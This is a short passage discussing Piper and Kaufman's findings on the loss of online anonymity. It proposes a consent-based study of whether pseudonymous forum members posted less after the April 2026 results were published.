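Piper advised people to expect to lose their anonymity, but didn't want them to rush to delete their old writing. Kaufman made suggestions about rewriting, but these don't show how many people have followed them, and successful disguises would be hard to count.

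Researchers could compare how often pseudonymous and named members of the same forum posted before and after April 2026, when Piper and Kaufman published their results. If only the pseudonymous members posted less afterward, that would suggest fear, especially if the drop was largest among those who also write a lot under their own names, since they are the easiest to identify. Researchers would need these members' cooperation, because finding them any other way would mean unmasking them.
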